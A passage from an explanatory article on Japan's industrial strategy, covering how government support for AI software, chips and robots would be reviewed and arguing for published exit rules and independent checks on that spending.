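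Hirano wanted AI software reviewed earlier than chips and robots. Tomoko Namba, president and chief executive of the internet company DeNA, said that AI and chips change so quickly that even six months between reviews could be too long. Noriko Endo of Waseda University said in July that a target as distant as 2040 may let officials avoid responsibility for early results, and that many of the people who approved the plan will have changed jobs or retired before anyone can judge it.

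The government has promised yearly checks and a full review of the fiscal plan about every five years, as well as new economic projections every six months. According to Hoshino, the draft Basic Policy also proposed reorganising an existing reform committee to examine spending, investment, policy results and debt together. Takaichi told ministers to set out who will do what, how and by when in the implementation plan, which is due by the end of the year.

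These reviews would meet many of Nagahama's requests, but the government does not appear to have published the exit rules Hirano wanted. Its promises don't specify which results would end support for a product. Most of the reviewers would also belong to the government that chose the products. Yoshinobu Tsutsui of Keidanren, who strongly supports the strategy, asked the July meeting to consider independent checks to make spending more effective and keep investors' trust.

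With clear exit rules from the start, a company would know what it had to achieve to keep its funding. Companies might object that such rules would make state support less predictable, but support can end without them if a future government runs short of money. The implementation plan would be a sensible place to publish the rules.
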